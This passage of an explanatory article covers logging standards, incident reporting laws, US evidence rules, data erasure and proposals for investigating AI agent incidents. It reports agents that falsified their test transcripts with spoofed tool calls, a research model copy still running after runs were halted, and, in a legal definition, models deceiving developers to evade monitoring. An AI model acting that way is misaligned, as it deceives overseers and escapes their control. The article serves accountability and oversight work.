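Two standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* describes prEN 18229-1 as setting out requirements and guidance on logging for organisations that supply AI systems in any sector. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one its public enquiry stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*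 (2025) gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard, which would leave providers about six months before the first deadline.

According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft international standard requires a clear logging strategy and records of normal operation, monitoring and human oversight. An annex gives a sample data structure that companies can adapt. If the EU formally recognises a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. If the final standard includes a section on log integrity, it could therefore make tamper-evident logs normal practice without any change to Article 12.

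### Incident reports under California and New York law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulate the developers of the most powerful models. They do not require a business that only uses an agent, such as the shop, to keep logs.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. In New York, the normal deadline is 72 hours.

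The definition of a critical incident leaves out most of the events that someone investigating agents would care about. It covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The exception for tests might not apply to the agents that falsified their OpenAI transcripts, because they were taking a test of hacking skills, which wasn't designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could still argue that small spoofed tool calls don't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

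These reporting duties don't include handing over raw logs, and SB 53 does not require an independent audit. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published safety documents if it keeps the unredacted text for five years. Those documents describe the company's precautions, but an investigator would still need the logs to check whether the company took them. To get the raw logs, the investigator would usually need a subpoena, a court order or the company's consent.

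### How a log becomes evidence in a US court

Suppose customers sue the shop in a US federal court over their lost orders and want to use the CloudTrail event for the deletion. They first have to authenticate it, which means offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. Two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence, both in force since December 2017, let a written certification do this in place of a witness:

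- **Rule 902(13)** covers records that an electronic system generates. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results, for example by explaining how CloudTrail records a call.
- **Rule 902(14)** covers copies of electronic data. A qualified person certifies that they checked the copy against the original, normally by comparing hashes.

The opposing party must receive notice and a fair chance to examine the record and the certification. It can still object on other grounds, including hearsay, which is a statement a person made outside the current proceedings that a party offers as proof that its content is true. Many federal courts hold that data a machine produced by itself is not hearsay, because no person made a statement. On that view, the main dispute about a CloudTrail event would be whether the system is reliable.

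A transcript is harder to classify because it mixes Mira's instructions, the model's text and the output of tools. Mira wrote her instructions as an employee, so the court may admit them as statements of the opposing party if the customers offer them against the shop. Courts have much less experience with a model's account of its own reasons, and the judge would also have to consider that such an account may prove little.

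Courts often admit records written by people under Rule 803(6), the hearsay exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its content, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept it in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. The court can still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. An engineer's routine note on the afternoon of the deletion could pass this test, but an entry the same engineer added from memory after the customers complained probably couldn't.

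Proposed Rule 707 could affect how courts treat an AI model's analysis of logs. It would apply the standard for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The party would have to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would probably cover a model's finding that a run was "probably malicious", but not a plain CloudTrail event, because the event contains no expert judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in reading the OpenAI transcripts show why a court might want such a test. The federal judiciary's rules committee took comments on the proposal until February 2026. The rule isn't in force, and under the normal procedure it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

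If an examiner copied and hashed the shop's log on 21 September, a matching hash at trial shows that the court has the same data the examiner had that day. It doesn't rule out an edit between the deletion on 14 September and the examiner's visit. CloudTrail's hourly signed digests can reveal edits made during nearly all of that week. Even with both hashes, the customers would need other evidence that the agent sent the command, and not somebody else with its credentials. They would also need to show that the shop hadn't left relevant events out of the trail.

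In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. The shop should therefore stop automatically deleting transcripts and cluster logs when customers start to threaten claims, and ask the model provider to keep its copy. If the shop loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they cannot be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the court make up for the resulting disadvantage to the customers. The court can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the shop only if it finds that the shop meant to deprive the customers of them.

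Under Rule 37(e), courts can penalize a party for losing records, but the rule doesn't require anyone to create them. A company that never recorded tool arguments therefore hasn't lost any records, although a jury may be less inclined to believe its account. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expect regulators, litigants and insurers to ask which system acted, under whose authority and with what permissions. They advise companies to test whether they can use their logs to reconstruct an agent's actions from prompt to outcome and distinguish them from a person's.

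### Keeping logs and erasing personal data

A complete transcript may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it for their purpose, and gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations. It makes exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims.

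The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. The German blog datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. After that, a company needs its own reason to keep personal data, such as an open claim. The shop needs such a reason from the first day, because its repair agent probably isn't high-risk and so the Act doesn't require the shop to keep logs.

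Write-once storage makes the conflict sharper, since nobody can remove an address from a locked file. There are three usual technical answers, and each costs some evidence:

| Method | What the company does | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | Leaves personal data out of the log | Details that later turn out to matter |
| Pseudonymisation | Replaces names with codes and stores the list of codes separately | The person's identity, if the list is gone |
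| Destroying keys | Encrypts each person's data under a separate key and deletes the key when the data should go | The content, although the entry's hash still verifies |

Pseudonymised data remain personal data for a company that can match the codes to names, so pseudonymisation reduces the risk but does not end the company's duties. Destroying an encryption key works only if no copy of the key or the plain text survives. Even then, a regulator may not accept that unreadable data count as erased.

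A court can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI's duty to preserve new output ended in September 2025. Companies that promise deletion should allow for such orders in their contracts.

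### Who should investigate an incident

In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents involving agents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these inquiries or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an inquiry should first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. It should then look for the cause, such as training runs that rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would address it.

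METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The following month, METR investigated at OpenAI for six days without access to the main model.

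Some proposals would give this work to a public body like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. In 2017, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a similar National Algorithms Safety Board. The NTSB can legally require airlines to hand over records, whereas METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident but doesn't decide who is liable, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. This may encourage witnesses to speak openly, but courts and regulators must still decide who is responsible.

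Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, would treat the incident as a failure of ordinary safeguards and begin with who decided what, rather than with the agents. They argue that a model has no intent of its own, that people at OpenAI set its goals and limits, and that talk of "rogue" agents helps the company present a management failure as a scientific mystery. They also point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

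Their main evidence is a sequence of decisions over 64 days, from 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, to 29 July, when the company found a last copy of the research model still running. In between, staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI had begun to stop the test runs on 19 July, so the period is 54 days if counted to that date. By either count, the company had weeks in which it could have acted.

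OpenAI's description of METR's task partly supports the objection. The company announced an assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident", and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. But the two approaches overlap more than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. METR's proposal also covers which safeguards were active and how training shaped the behaviour, and managers decide those matters. An inquiry into management would also need the transcripts, because nobody can judge the decision of 27 June to let the test continue without knowing what the agents were doing that day.

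The approaches differ more in the records they need. A transcript cannot show why the on-call staff let the run continue. Those reasons would be in incident tickets, messages and approvals, which none of the proposed formats for agent logs fully covers. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that a company should record the evidence and reasons behind every decision to restart a halted test, and that outside evaluators should be able to examine those decisions. He also wants the evaluators' access protected when their conclusions are unwelcome.

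Singh reports that OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. OpenAI also backed a provision in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, that would require independent verification. The promise is voluntary, and employee-level access may not include senior managers' messages.

### The official inquiries

As of 3 November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues listed inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a US Senate subcommittee, a coalition of state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had also taken up the matter individually. California's attorney general had served an investigative subpoena, and Florida's had asked a court for a temporary injunction.

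The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, so it may be able to compare how the two companies keep and search their records.

These bodies can compel a company to produce documents, a power that METR and Redwood Research lacked. They can demand raw transcripts and the messages in which staff discussed the alert of 27 June. They can obtain only records that still exist, but destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.
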